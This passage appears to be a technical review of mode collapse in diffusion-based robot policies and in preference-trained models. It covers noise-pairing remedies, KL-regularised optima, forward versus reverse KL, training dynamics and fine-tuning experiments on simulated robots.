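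This calculated version, which Zhang and colleagues call an analytical denoiser, produced both directions about equally often on Push-T. They gave it 256 samples of starting noise and matched each resulting movement to the nearest demonstrated one. The matches included 174 different demonstrated movements, with both directions represented. From the same samples, the ten trained networks covered only 2.6 demonstrated movements on average, and three of them covered just one. The method can therefore keep both directions, but the trained networks had become almost insensitive to the starting noise, which should have determined the direction.

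Zhang and colleagues measured this insensitivity directly. At the noise level where the two directions begin to separate, they shifted the noisy input from one direction towards the other and recorded how far the estimate moved. The analytical denoiser's estimate moved by 4.29 and the trained networks' by 0.24, or 5.6% as much. An invented example shows the danger of such a weak response. Suppose the correct estimate is $x$, for $x$ between −1 and +1, but the network has learned $0.1+0.056x$. The constant 0.1 is an accident of training, but it is large enough to make the estimate positive for every $x$ in the range, so every run drifts to the right.

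### Overlapping noise paths and the matching remedy

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak response to the way ordinary training pairs each demonstrated movement with random noise. A short stretch of robot movement consists of relatively few numbers, and the movements for different modes can lie close together, so they overlap once noise is added. The network is then trained on nearly the same noisy input paired sometimes with a clockwise movement and sometimes with an anticlockwise one. Its best output in that region is an average, as in regression, and it has to learn from limited data exactly where to stop averaging. If it learns this too weakly, small chance effects in training send all runs to one side, and the robot's own movement can then push the situation further that way. Images consist of many more numbers and lie further apart, so Zhang and colleagues expect less severe overlap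 in image generators.

The remedy is to choose the pairs deliberately. For each batch of $B$ movements, training draws $B$ samples of noise as usual and then looks for the pairing with the smallest total distance:

$$\pi^*=\arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left\|\tilde a_i-\varepsilon_{\pi(i)}\right\|$$

Here $\tilde a_i$ is the $i$-th movement after rescaling, $\varepsilon_{\pi(i)}$ is the noise assigned to it, and $\pi$ is a pairing (not a policy, as elsewhere). The standard Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. Suppose a batch holds the steering actions −1 and +1 and the noise samples −0.3 and 0.8. Pairing −1 with −0.3 and +1 with 0.8 gives a total distance of 0.9, while the opposite pairing gives 3.1. Over many batches, noise on one side becomes associated with left and noise on the other side with right. The pairing doesn't change the noise in the batch or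 how the robot uses the finished policy.

With matching, the networks' response rose from 5.6% to about 45% of the analytical denoiser's. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on seven tasks, including two in which a real humanoid robot could use either arm.

| Task | Ways | Rarest way, ordinary training | Rarest way, with matching | Success, ordinary training | Success, with matching |
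|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2 | 2.4% | 35.0% | 95.2% (area covered) | 95.4% (area covered) |
| Stacking blocks | 2 | 3.3% | 20.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Placing bread | 2 | 4.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Fruit to plate (real robot) | 2 | 0% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Can to bin (real robot) | 2 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Placing a shoe | 4 | 0% | 16.0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Rotating a QR code | 4 | 0% | 11.1% | 86.7% | 73.3% |

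The gains in variety are large, but success fell on five of the seven tasks, partly because the robot now attempts things it does badly. In the QR-code task, the recovered method appeared in 5 of 45 runs and succeeded in 2 of them. At a mode-coverage threshold of 80%, this policy covers two of the four methods, the same number as the ordinary policy. In the shoe task, by contrast, the recovered method succeeded in six of seven runs, and coverage rose from three methods to four. The real-robot results come from one trained policy of each kind, and the drop from 75% to 60% is a difference of three runs out of twenty.

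The results also depend on when matching starts. On Push-T, starting it at the beginning of training gave about the same balance, but the policy covered 5 percentage points less of the target area. When Zhang and colleagues started it at epoch 100 instead of epoch 50 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the favoured direction's share rose from 65% to 77%, because ordinary training had already been narrowing the policy. They recommend starting once the robot does the task reasonably well, while it still shows every known mode. Following this rule requires a list of the modes, although the matching itself doesn't.

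Narrowing during training may also explain part of the difference from D3IL, where diffusion policies kept much more variety. D3IL tested the checkpoint that best predicted held-out demonstrations, which may have come from earlier in training. The tasks and amounts of data also differed, and nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other.

### Whether several modes explain the success of generative policies

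If most diffusion policies on Push-T go only one way, their high success rates can't come from having learned both ways. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) reached this conclusion from a much broader set of tests in *Much Ado About Noising*. On 28 benchmarks, they compared regression with flow policies, which, like diffusion policies, turn noise into movement. Earlier comparisons had often given the newer methods better networks, but Pan and colleagues used the same networks for both and made the regression version by fixing the noise at zero. Flow policies did more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, all of which required high precision, such as hanging up a tool. There was no substantial gap on Push-T, which people had thought of as a test of several modes.

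They also looked for modes directly by sampling a flow policy repeatedly in positions chosen to be as ambiguous as possible, including one on the symmetry axis of the Push-T block. The samples formed a single cluster, and on Push-T they all went to one side. They then replaced each sampled movement with the average of 64 samples. If the policy had held two opposite modes, averaging should have caused failures like the crash in the steering example. Success barely changed, falling from 97% to 95% on Push-T and from 80% to 76% on the tool task. The averaging test is weaker evidence for tasks in which the robot seldom has to choose between distinct movements, because averaging does no harm elsewhere.

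Pan and colleagues then removed variety from the data. They recorded new demonstrations of the tool task from a flow policy with its noise fixed at zero, so the demonstrator always did the same thing in the same situation. A flow policy trained on these demonstrations still beat regression, by 72% to 64%. They conclude that hidden variety doesn't explain the flow policy's advantage. It may explain part of it, though, because the gap was 20 percentage points with the original human demonstrations (78% to 58%) and only 8 with the new ones. The new demonstrations may also have been easier to imitate for other reasons.

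How the network computes its answer does seem to matter. Pan and colleagues built a policy that makes a first guess at the movement and then corrects it once. During training, they added noise to the input of the correction step and taught the network the right answer at both steps. In use, the policy always gives the same movement for the same view, yet it roughly matched the flow policies. On one set of ten language-guided tasks, it succeeded in 82.2% of runs, against 81.6% for the flow policy and 78.0% for the better regression version. Neither the repeated computation nor the noise was enough alone. Pan and colleagues think the combination helps the robot keep to plausible movements after small errors take it off the demonstrated path, but they don't know why.

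One of their results also shows that variety in a robot's behaviour can easily be misleading. In the kitchen task, they recorded 1,000 runs of each kind of policy and counted the different orders in which it completed the subtasks. Policies with no randomness used about as many orders as flow policies did, because they had learned to respond differently to small differences in the situation, like the robot in the previous section that always goes left from A and always goes right from B.

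### One recorded action for each situation

Pan and colleagues suspect that the data are the cause. A robot's view of a scene consists of so many numbers that no two demonstrations contain exactly the same view. If one driver steers left and another steers right a moment later in slightly different light, the recordings are equally consistent with the drivers choosing freely and with the light determining the direction. In a simple test with two actions recorded for the same situation, flow policies learned both. In realistic tasks, Pan and colleagues found that the policies usually learned a rule that switches sharply from one action to another as the situation changes.

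Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, tested this explanation by varying the number of actions per situation while keeping the amount of data fixed. In an artificial task with four valid kinds of action, they trained one diffusion policy on 1,000 situations with one action each, another on 100 situations with ten each, and a third on 10 situations with a hundred each. On situations from the training data, entropy was 0 for the policy trained with one action per situation and 1 for the policy trained with a hundred. All three policies largely reproduced memorised examples, but with a hundred actions per situation those examples included all four kinds. For the policy trained with one action per situation, raising the number of samples from 10 to 100 uncovered hardly any more modes.

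They then applied the idea to a simulated robot that unloads boxes from a truck. The demonstrator was a planning program, so they could generate ten plans from exactly the same state. In one state with four possible grasps, ten samples from the policy trained on these plans used three of them, while ten samples from an ordinary policy all used the same one. Collecting these data took about 30 times as much computing as the usual method, and with human demonstrators someone would have to restore the scene before every repetition. More ordinary data can also work. With 100,000 examples of the artificial task, the policy trained on one action per situation did about as well as the others. Chew Chia and colleagues leave open whether the largest robot models have enough data to avoid the problem. None of these experiments involved language models, which learn from far more examples.

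Sparse data can't be the whole explanation. In the Push-T experiment of Zhang and colleagues, the analytical denoiser drew on at least 174 demonstrated movements for the same view of the table, yet the trained policies still nearly all went one way. Datres and colleagues found that diffusion and flow policies kept nearly all of 16 routes in two artificial navigation tasks, although many of their runs then failed. They attribute some of these failures to the network having to send neighbouring samples of noise to widely separated routes. If its output changes too gradually, the noise in between produces movements that follow no valid route. The number of demonstrations, their arrangement, how noise is paired with movements and the network's smoothness all seem to matter, but no experiment has varied them together.

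### What a benchmark score leaves out

Standard benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring the benefits of several modes, because their demonstrations contain little variety and a second mode could rarely improve a policy's score. Datres and colleagues estimated how many distinct actions the demonstrations contain for similar situations. They first checked their method on artificial data with 2, 4 and 16 modes and recovered almost exactly those numbers. For movements of 30 steps, the estimates were 1.005 for Push-T, 1.03 for LIBERO (a widely used set of language-guided tasks) and 1.23 for the kitchen task. The estimate for the tissue-grasping data, which contain two grasps, was 2.27. These figures are averages over all situations in a dataset, so a few situations may still have several modes even when the average is near 1.

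Benchmark scores also don't usually measure whether a robot has alternative methods. They count how often it finishes the job under conditions like those of its demonstrations, so one reliable method is enough for a perfect score. In the can-to-bin task, the robot that used only one arm succeeded every time, while the robot that used both succeeded in 90% of its runs. The first robot scored higher despite having lost the use of an arm, but the scores would have been different if something had blocked the arm it favoured.

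Pan and colleagues have therefore shown that generative policies don't need several modes to do well on these benchmarks. Several modes could still be useful elsewhere, and they limit their claim to imitation, leaving open whether it holds for reinforcement learning or large-scale pretraining. Variety helped in the truck experiment, where Chew Chia and colleagues had the robot generate several candidate plans, try them in simulation and carry out the best. With ten candidates, the policy trained on repeated demonstrations clearly outperformed an ordinary policy with a hundred, because most of the ordinary policy's candidates were versions of the same plan. Adding random noise to the ordinary policy was a poor substitute, since it made the robot's movements less precise without restoring the planner's other choices.

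### Comparing a policy with its own past

To tell whether preference training erased a way of acting, we therefore need to compare the fine-tuned policy with the reference policy, the one from which fine-tuning began, using the same starting positions. Suppose a fine-tuned Push-T policy always goes clockwise, and its demonstrations were evenly split between the two directions. Compared with the demonstrations, clockwise gained 50 percentage points. But if the reference policy already went clockwise in 97.6% of its runs, fine-tuning added only 2.4 points. Another policy trained on the same data with a different seed can't replace the reference policy in this comparison, because it may favour the opposite direction.

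Such a comparison also requires many runs. If the reference policy takes a direction 2.4% of the time, 124 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Imitation training also narrows a policy as it goes on, so some of the modes lost during fine-tuning might have been lost even without preferences. Researchers could check this by giving a second copy of the reference policy the same amount of additional imitation training and counting the modes it keeps.

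## Why optimising a preference reward concentrates a policy

Suppose a reference policy for Push-T turns the block clockwise and anticlockwise equally often, but a reward model gives clockwise turns a reward of 0.1 and anticlockwise turns a reward of 0. A policy that always turned the block clockwise would raise the average reward from 0.05 to 0.1. Its KL divergence from the reference policy would be 0.69, which adds a penalty of 0.69β. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.069, more than the gain of 0.05. With β = 0.01, the penalty is only 0.007, so the policy that always turns clockwise scores better than one that uses both directions equally, even though both are good.

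### The best policy under a penalty

The highest-scoring policy usually lies somewhere between an even split and a single direction, and a short calculation finds it. For one situation, the objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. Both are averages over the policy's own responses, so one can merge them into a single sum:

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

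The expression in the last denominator would be a policy if its values added up to 1. Dividing by their total, $Z$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training cannot change $Z$, and a KL divergence is 0 when two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Physicists call this a Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists were using the same form by 2007, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

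GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the formula to compare any two responses. $Z$ cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

The table applies this to a robot that can go clockwise or anticlockwise. Each pair of numbers gives the percentage of runs in each direction, clockwise first.

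| Reference policy | Rewards | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | Clockwise 0.1 higher | 52 / 48 | 73 / 27 | 99.995 / 0.005 |
| 90 / 10 | Equal | 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 |
| 90 / 10 | Anticlockwise 0.1 higher | 89 / 11 | 77 / 23 | 0.04 / 99.96 |

If a policy starts out equally likely to go clockwise or anticlockwise, a reward gap of 0.1 gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of clockwise at β = 0.01. A robot that did the task once a minute, day and night, would go anticlockwise about once every 15 days. Yet under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 means that judges choose clockwise only 52.5% of the time.

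Developers use very different values of β. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the public training toolkit Open-instruct uses 0.05, which gives odds of about 7 to 1 in this example. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common, and at that value the odds exceed 10⁴³ to 1. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments with a chatbot, training raised the average reward from 10.9 to about 15, so gaps much larger than 0.1 are probably normal for that reward model.

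When the rewards are equal, the exponential factor is 1, so the policy keeps the reference ratio at every β. Even very strong optimisation leaves a 90/10 split unchanged. Suppose the reference policy goes clockwise in 45% of runs, anticlockwise in 5%, and fails in the other 50%. If success in either direction earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, strong optimisation changes these rates to about 90%, 10% and 0%. Entropy over the three results falls, but only because the robot stops failing. The rarer successful direction becomes twice as common.

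Preference training can even make a policy more varied if the rarer mode has the higher reward. In the table's last row, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 brings the two directions closer together. They become equally likely at β ≈ 0.046, where

$$r(y_2)-r(y_1)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}$$

Below that value, the trained policy favours the direction that used to be rare. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two good answers, where the better one was less common in the reference policy. The formula predicted the switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

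For text, a mode includes many possible replies, and two modes with equal average rewards can still end up out of balance. Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to advise the woman with the job offer to stay or to go. Every reply in favour of staying has a reward of 0.5, while half the replies in favour of going have a reward of 0.4 and the other half 0.6, so the averages are equal. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy advises going 61% of the time. At β = 0.01, the odds of it advising going are about 11,000 to 1, because a small β gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring replies. The reward model might score a reply 0.6 rather than 0.5 because of a turn of phrase unrelated to the advice.

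### Collapse as the correct solution

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a loss of variety often comes from the objective itself, although researchers often blame faulty training, such as too little exploration. If the optimum has only one mode, more computing power, better data or a better algorithm will bring the policy closer to having one mode.

They identify two common settings in which this happens. One is a weak penalty with unequal rewards, as in the 22,000-to-1 example. The other is equal rewards with a reference policy that strongly favours one of the good answers. The second counts as collapse because they call a policy multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. That definition makes sense for drug design, one of their applications, where chemists want many different promising molecules. But if a policy splits 99 to 1 between two good answers both before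 and after training, training has failed to make the rare answer more common but hasn't erased it.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is never 0 and so every response that the reference policy could give keeps some probability. The mathematics is right, but that probability might be only 1 in 22,000, and practically no user would see an alternative that rare by default.

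Real training may also stop well short of the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues' theory describes. They fine-tuned a small language model on users' chat messages with a learned reward model, then drew ten answers to each of a separate set of prompts. Before training, the ten answers included an average of 4.0 that were meaningfully different. After training with two standard methods, the averages were 3.96 and 3.88, differences well within the margin of error. Another measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The reward had risen by about four points, but the model was still far from giving a single answer.

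### Forward and reverse KL

A popular explanation of mode collapse blames the direction of the KL divergence. The penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL divergence, an average over the new policy's responses. The forward version takes its average over the reference policy's responses instead:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

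Forward KL becomes infinite if the new policy drops a response that the reference policy could give. The common slogan that reverse KL seeks modes and forward KL covers them is incomplete, so developers can't count on keeping several modes just by switching the penalty to forward KL.

The slogan describes fitting a simple model to a complicated target. If the target has two peaks and the model can only form a single bell curve, minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both peaks and the valley between them. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a large neural network can form two peaks. It can therefore match the target exactly, which makes the divergence 0 in both directions.

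RLHF also uses the divergence as a penalty alongside a reward, so reversing its direction changes the target. With a forward penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the robot with an even start and a reward gap of 0.1, this gives 71/29 at β = 0.1, 95/5 at β = 0.01 and 99.5/0.5 at β = 0.001. If the rewards are equal, the reference ratio again stays the same. Forward KL can therefore lead to a policy with practically one mode too. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a general version of this result. However strict one's definition of concentration, a fixed KL penalty fails to prevent it once the reward gap is large enough relative to β.

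The direction of the KL penalty can matter more than GX-Chen and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the number of modes depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference policy, and less on the type of KL. But if the reference policy gives two modes equal probability, a reward gap of 4.6β is enough to put 99% of the probability on one mode under a reverse penalty, while a forward penalty requires a gap of 49.5β. As the gap grows, the probability of the less rewarded mode shrinks exponentially under reverse KL, but only in inverse proportion to the gap under forward KL.

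*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the difference arises because a forward KL penalty amounts to continued imitation of the reference policy's responses, so training keeps including examples of the less rewarded mode. However, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with reverse KL in a test on mathematics problems, probably because forward KL kept the model's answers more varied than the problems required.

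### The likelier answer gets the larger update

One experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues produced more collapse than their formula predicts. They asked a language model to choose 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either answer equally if it was correctly formatted. The optimal policy should keep the ratio of 1s to 2s that the model had before training. Yet in all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model came to give only one of the two answers. Most runs settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start. The rest settled on 2, which can't be the optimum when the rewards are equal.

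Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the course of training instead of its end point. They analyse a policy with one adjustable number $z_i$ for each outcome, where the probability $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i}$. Training increases the average reward, $\bar r$, in very small steps and without a penalty. Each $z_i$ then changes at the rate $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$. The factor $p_i$ is there because the policy learns from its own attempts, and a common outcome occurs in more of them. It follows that

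$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)-p_j\,(r_j-\bar r)$$

If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the more common one gets the larger update, which widens the gap between their probabilities. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is "inevitable" and that the ratios between outcomes' probabilities grow exponentially, even when rewards are equal.

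Their own equation supports a weaker conclusion. Let the robot go clockwise in 60% of runs, go anticlockwise in 30% and fail in 10%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is $1-p_3$, where $p_3$ is the failure rate, so both good directions are better than average by $p_3$. The equation becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}=(p_1-p_2)\,p_3$$

Its value at the start is 0.03, so the policy does shift towards clockwise. But as the robot learns to stop failing, $p_3$ shrinks and the drift slows. In a numerical solution, the ratio of clockwise to anticlockwise rises from 2 to about 4 by the time the failure rate falls to 1%, and to about 10 by the time it falls to 0.1%. The fall from 1% to 0.1% takes roughly ten times as long as the fall from 10% to 1%.

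The failure rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. The sum of such terms grows without limit, so the ratio does too. In this idealised case, the policy therefore eventually collapses unless the two directions start exactly level. However, the ratio grows no faster than about the square root of training time, which is far slower than exponential growth, so a training run of ordinary length could easily end with both directions still in use.

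If all the rewards are equal, every outcome earns exactly the average. Both terms on the right-hand side of the equation are then 0, so the probabilities don't change, however uneven they are at the start. This contradicts the claim that the more common outcome gets a larger update even when all rewards are equal. In their closing summary, Sinha and colleagues say more mildly that these updates "contribute to collapse".

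The equation also shows that training can temporarily favour a worse method. Suppose a common method has a probability of 80% and a reward of 0.9, a better but rarer method has 10% and a reward of 1, and the remaining 10% are failures with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.82. The common method gets an update of 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 and the better one gets 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018, so the common method at first increases its lead. If developers stopped training at this stage, the better method would be rarer relative to the common one than it was before training.

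These results are compatible with the optimum derived earlier, because Sinha and colleagues analysed training without a penalty. A KL penalty replaces each reward $r_i$ in their equation with

$$r_i-\beta\log\frac{p_i}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}}$$

A mode that has grown beyond its reference probability now has a lower effective reward. The policy stops changing only when the effective reward is the same for every outcome, which is the case at $\pi^*$. The ratio of clockwise to anticlockwise would first rise above 2 and then, given enough time, return to 2, but the return can be very slow because a rare mode's update still contains the small factor $p_i$. In practice, a policy may stop sampling the mode and so get no signal from it, as *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) notes in a study of image generators.

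Chance can also cause collapse. The equation describes the average effect of very many samples, while real training uses small batches. A mode with a probability of 10% will be missing from a batch of ten about 35% of the time. Even if the average update is 0, a series of lucky and unlucky batches can move a policy toward one mode, which may be why some of the models in the random-number experiment settled on 2. The risk depends on the algorithm, because some methods subtract the batch's average reward from each reward, so a batch in which every answer gets the same reward has no effect.

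In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in a small model that learned to find routes through a network of 100 points. Any valid route earned the same reward, yet the variety of the model's routes kept falling even after it could solve every training problem. In their set-up, each round of training amounts to imitating the model's own correct answers, so routes that happen to be missing from one round become less likely in the next. Adding a KL penalty preserved variety but sometimes made the model less accurate.

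In a simple grid world, Sinha and colleagues gave two destinations the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. Choosing all 42 paths equally often would have split the visits 83 to 17. The policy found both destinations early in training, and the objective included a bonus for randomness, yet it ended up going to the easier one nearly every time. When they cancelled the factor $p_i$ by dividing each reward by the outcome's frequency, the policy kept visiting both.

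### What direct preference optimisation adds

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF when people's choices imply finite reward gaps. For example, if six in ten judges prefer clockwise, a policy that starts from a reference policy choosing each direction half the time should end up going clockwise 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

A further problem is that the gap grows without limit as judges approach unanimity. If 99 judges in 100 prefer clockwise, the gap that best fits their choices is 4.6, and if 999 in 1,000 do, it is 6.9. If all of them do, no finite gap fits best, because a larger one always makes their choices slightly more probable. An infinite gap gives the rejected direction a probability of 0 at any β, so the penalty can no longer keep that direction in the policy. Azar and colleagues made this criticism in 2024, when they proposed an alternative called identity preference optimisation (IPO).

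Agreement in a dataset can easily be accidental. If 80% of people would choose clockwise but only one person judges the pair, the data contain a single choice and no dissent. RLHF has the same problem in principle, but its reward model usually doesn't fit every choice perfectly, which keeps the reward gaps moderate. DPO has no separate reward model to limit them this way.

IPO avoids infinite gaps by giving training a finite target. For each pair, training should raise the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by 1/(2β) and then stop. At β = 0.1 the rise is 5, which takes a policy from even odds to 148 to 1 in favour of the chosen response. The rejected direction keeps some probability, but the robot would hardly ever use it.

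DPO can also raise the probability of outputs that nobody preferred. Its loss depends only on how the probability of the chosen response has changed relative to that of the rejected one. Suppose a reference policy gives the chosen response a probability of 40%, the rejected one 40% and all other responses 20%. The table shows two policies with the same DPO loss on this pair, since both make the chosen response 10 times as likely as the rejected one.

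| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Intended result | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| Unintended result | 20% | 2% | 78% |

In the unintended result, even the response people chose has lost half its probability. This couldn't happen if each response had its own adjustable number, as in the analysis by Sinha and colleagues, because a DPO step would then always make the chosen response more likely. But a language model uses the same weights for all its responses. When the chosen and rejected replies share most of their wording, a change that makes the rejected one less likely can also make the chosen one less likely. The lost probability could move to a third good answer or to nonsense. Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so it can't detect and correct the shift.

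### When several modes should survive

According to the formula for the optimum, a mode survives if its reference probability is high enough and its reward is close enough to that of the best mode, where how close depends on β. If two modes start with equal probability, the one with the lower reward keeps at least 10% of the probability as long as the reward gap is no more than 2.2β, which is 0.22 at β = 0.1 but only 0.022 at β = 0.01. The limit is tighter for a mode that starts at 10%. To keep at least 5%, its reward can be at most 0.75β below that of the common mode.

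Small gaps are most likely when judges are nearly indifferent between the alternatives, or when the reward only records whether a response is good enough. A pass-or-fail reward is safest when combined with a penalty. Without one, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the reward determines how often the policy is correct but not how it splits its responses among correct answers, so nothing corrects a drift towards any particular split. Even a small penalty makes the reference policy's split the only optimum. Alternatively, developers can adjust the rewards to offset differences in the reference policy, as in a remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose.

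Training also has to keep sampling every mode, or the policy may never reach an optimum that includes them all. Larger batches make it less likely that a rare mode disappears by chance. Basic DPO instead needs data that cover every mode worth keeping and include enough disagreement to keep the implied reward gaps small.

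## What happens to robot policies when they are fine-tuned

Longhini and colleagues presented the most complete count of a robot policy's modes before and after fine-tuning at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They rewarded simulated robots for progress towards a goal and did not use human comparisons between ways of reaching it. The results are still relevant to preference training because RLHF uses the same kind of reinforcement learning once it has a reward model.

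### Five tasks and four kinds of fine-tuning

The tasks were:

- Reach: a robot arm touches a ball, passing an obstacle on the left or the right.
- Lift: the arm stands a peg upright, grasping it from its red or its blue side.
- Avoid: the arm crosses a finish line by any of 24 routes between obstacles.
- Locomotion: a four-legged robot walks to any one of four goals.
- Kitchen: the arm completes any three of four chores, such as moving a kettle, in any order.

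Longhini and colleagues first trained a diffusion policy for each task by imitation. Most of these reference policies behaved in varied ways, unlike the Push-T policies of Zhang and colleagues, which had nearly all settled on one direction before any fine-tuning. They compared four standard kinds of fine-tuning. Residual fine-tuning leaves the diffusion policy unchanged and trains a small network to add a limited correction to each movement. Steering also leaves the policy unchanged, but trains a network to choose the policy's starting noise. The other two are versions of direct fine-tuning, which changes the policy's weights. One was applied to the last two rounds of noise removal and the other to the last ten.

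Each cell below gives the success rate, the number of modes covered (those with a success rate of at least 80%) and the entropy. The figures are averages over three training runs, so the number of modes can be a fraction.

| Task (modes) | Reference | Residual | Steering | Direct, 2 rounds | Direct, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (2) | 32%, 0, 0.99 | 100%, 2, 0.98 | 98%, 2, 0.97 | 93%, 2, 0.66 | 99%, 2, 0.97 |
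| Lift (2) | 14%, 0, 0.97 | 100%, 1, 0 | 78%, 0.67, 0.98 | 99%, 1, 0.05 | 100%, 1, 0.02 |
| Avoid (24) | 94%, 20, 0.63 | 98%, 1, 0 | 100%, 2, 0.01 | 100%, 6.33, 0.13 | 100%, 1, 0 |
| Locomotion (4) | 41%, 0, 0.96 | 98%, 3.67, 0.90 | 100%, 1, 0 | 99%, 1.33, 0.09 | 100%, 1.67, 0.15 |
| Kitchen (24) | 0%, 0, 0.33 | 100%, 1, 0 | 99%, 1, 0.01 | 56%, 0.67, 0.08 | 100%, 1, 0 |

Avoid is the clearest case of erasure, because the reference policy was already good at it. Coverage fell from 20 routes to between 1 and about 6, while success rose to nearly 100%. Even the figure of 6 overstates the remaining variety, because an entropy of 0.13 over 24 routes is equivalent to dividing runs equally among about 1.5 routes ($24^{0.13}$). The reference policy's entropy of 0.63 is equivalent to about 7.4 routes.

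In Lift, coverage rose from 0 to 1 under most methods, but only because the reference policy rarely succeeded. The entropy shows that under three of the four methods, the robot learned to lift the peg reliably from one side and almost stopped using the other. Steering kept both sides equally common, but with a 78% success rate, each side often fell just below the coverage threshold.

No method lost a mode in Reach, although one version of direct fine-tuning ended with an average entropy of 0.66, which corresponds to a split of about 83 to 17. In locomotion, small residual corrections preserved most of the four goals, while the other methods usually left one or two. The kitchen policy started with less variety and could not finish three chores. After fine-tuning with each of the four methods, it used the same order: kettle, burner, light switch. Four different methods would be unlikely to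 produce the same order by chance, so the reward or the reference policy probably favoured it.

### What predicts collapse

Longhini and colleagues conclude that modes disappear when some earn more reward than others, or when the rewarded behaviour differs from what the demonstrators did. They tested the second cause in a simple simulation in which a point moves from the centre of a plane to any of four equally rewarded goals. The reference policy could reach all four. They then rotated the goals so that the demonstrated paths no longer led exactly to them, and fine-tuned the policy.

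After a rotation of 22.5 degrees, residual fine-tuning still covered all four goals, and the two-round version of direct fine-tuning covered 2.33 on average. After a rotation of 45 degrees, residual fine-tuning covered 2 and the two-round version covered 1.67. Steering covered one goal after the smaller rotation and usually failed after the larger one, because it can only select from movements that the unchanged policy already makes.

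Equal rewards are therefore not enough to preserve a mode, probably because the policy happens to reach the new goals sooner on some paths than on others, and the more common successes then get larger updates. The standard methods have no mechanism for restoring the old balance, whereas a KL penalty would eventually restore it when rewards are equal.

The evidence that unequal rewards are a cause is less direct. It comes mainly from Avoid, where shorter routes may have had an advantage. Longhini and colleagues did not change the reward of one route while keeping everything else the same.

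How far training lets the policy move from the reference policy also matters. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) describes a toy task with equally rewarded goals, in which a tight limit on this movement preserved several goals and a looser one led to a single goal. Such limits do not always preserve variety, however. Residual corrections, which are limited by design, preserved it in locomotion but eliminated it in Lift.

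Larger robot models show similar narrowing. *ExToken* (2026) reports on a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The model's runs grew steadily more alike during reinforcement learning, while its success rate levelled off early. But the model had started from a single demonstration, so it may have had few alternatives to lose. In *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025), standard reinforcement learning tended to settle on one solution, while a method designed to encourage variety found several.

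### A reward for recognisable behaviour

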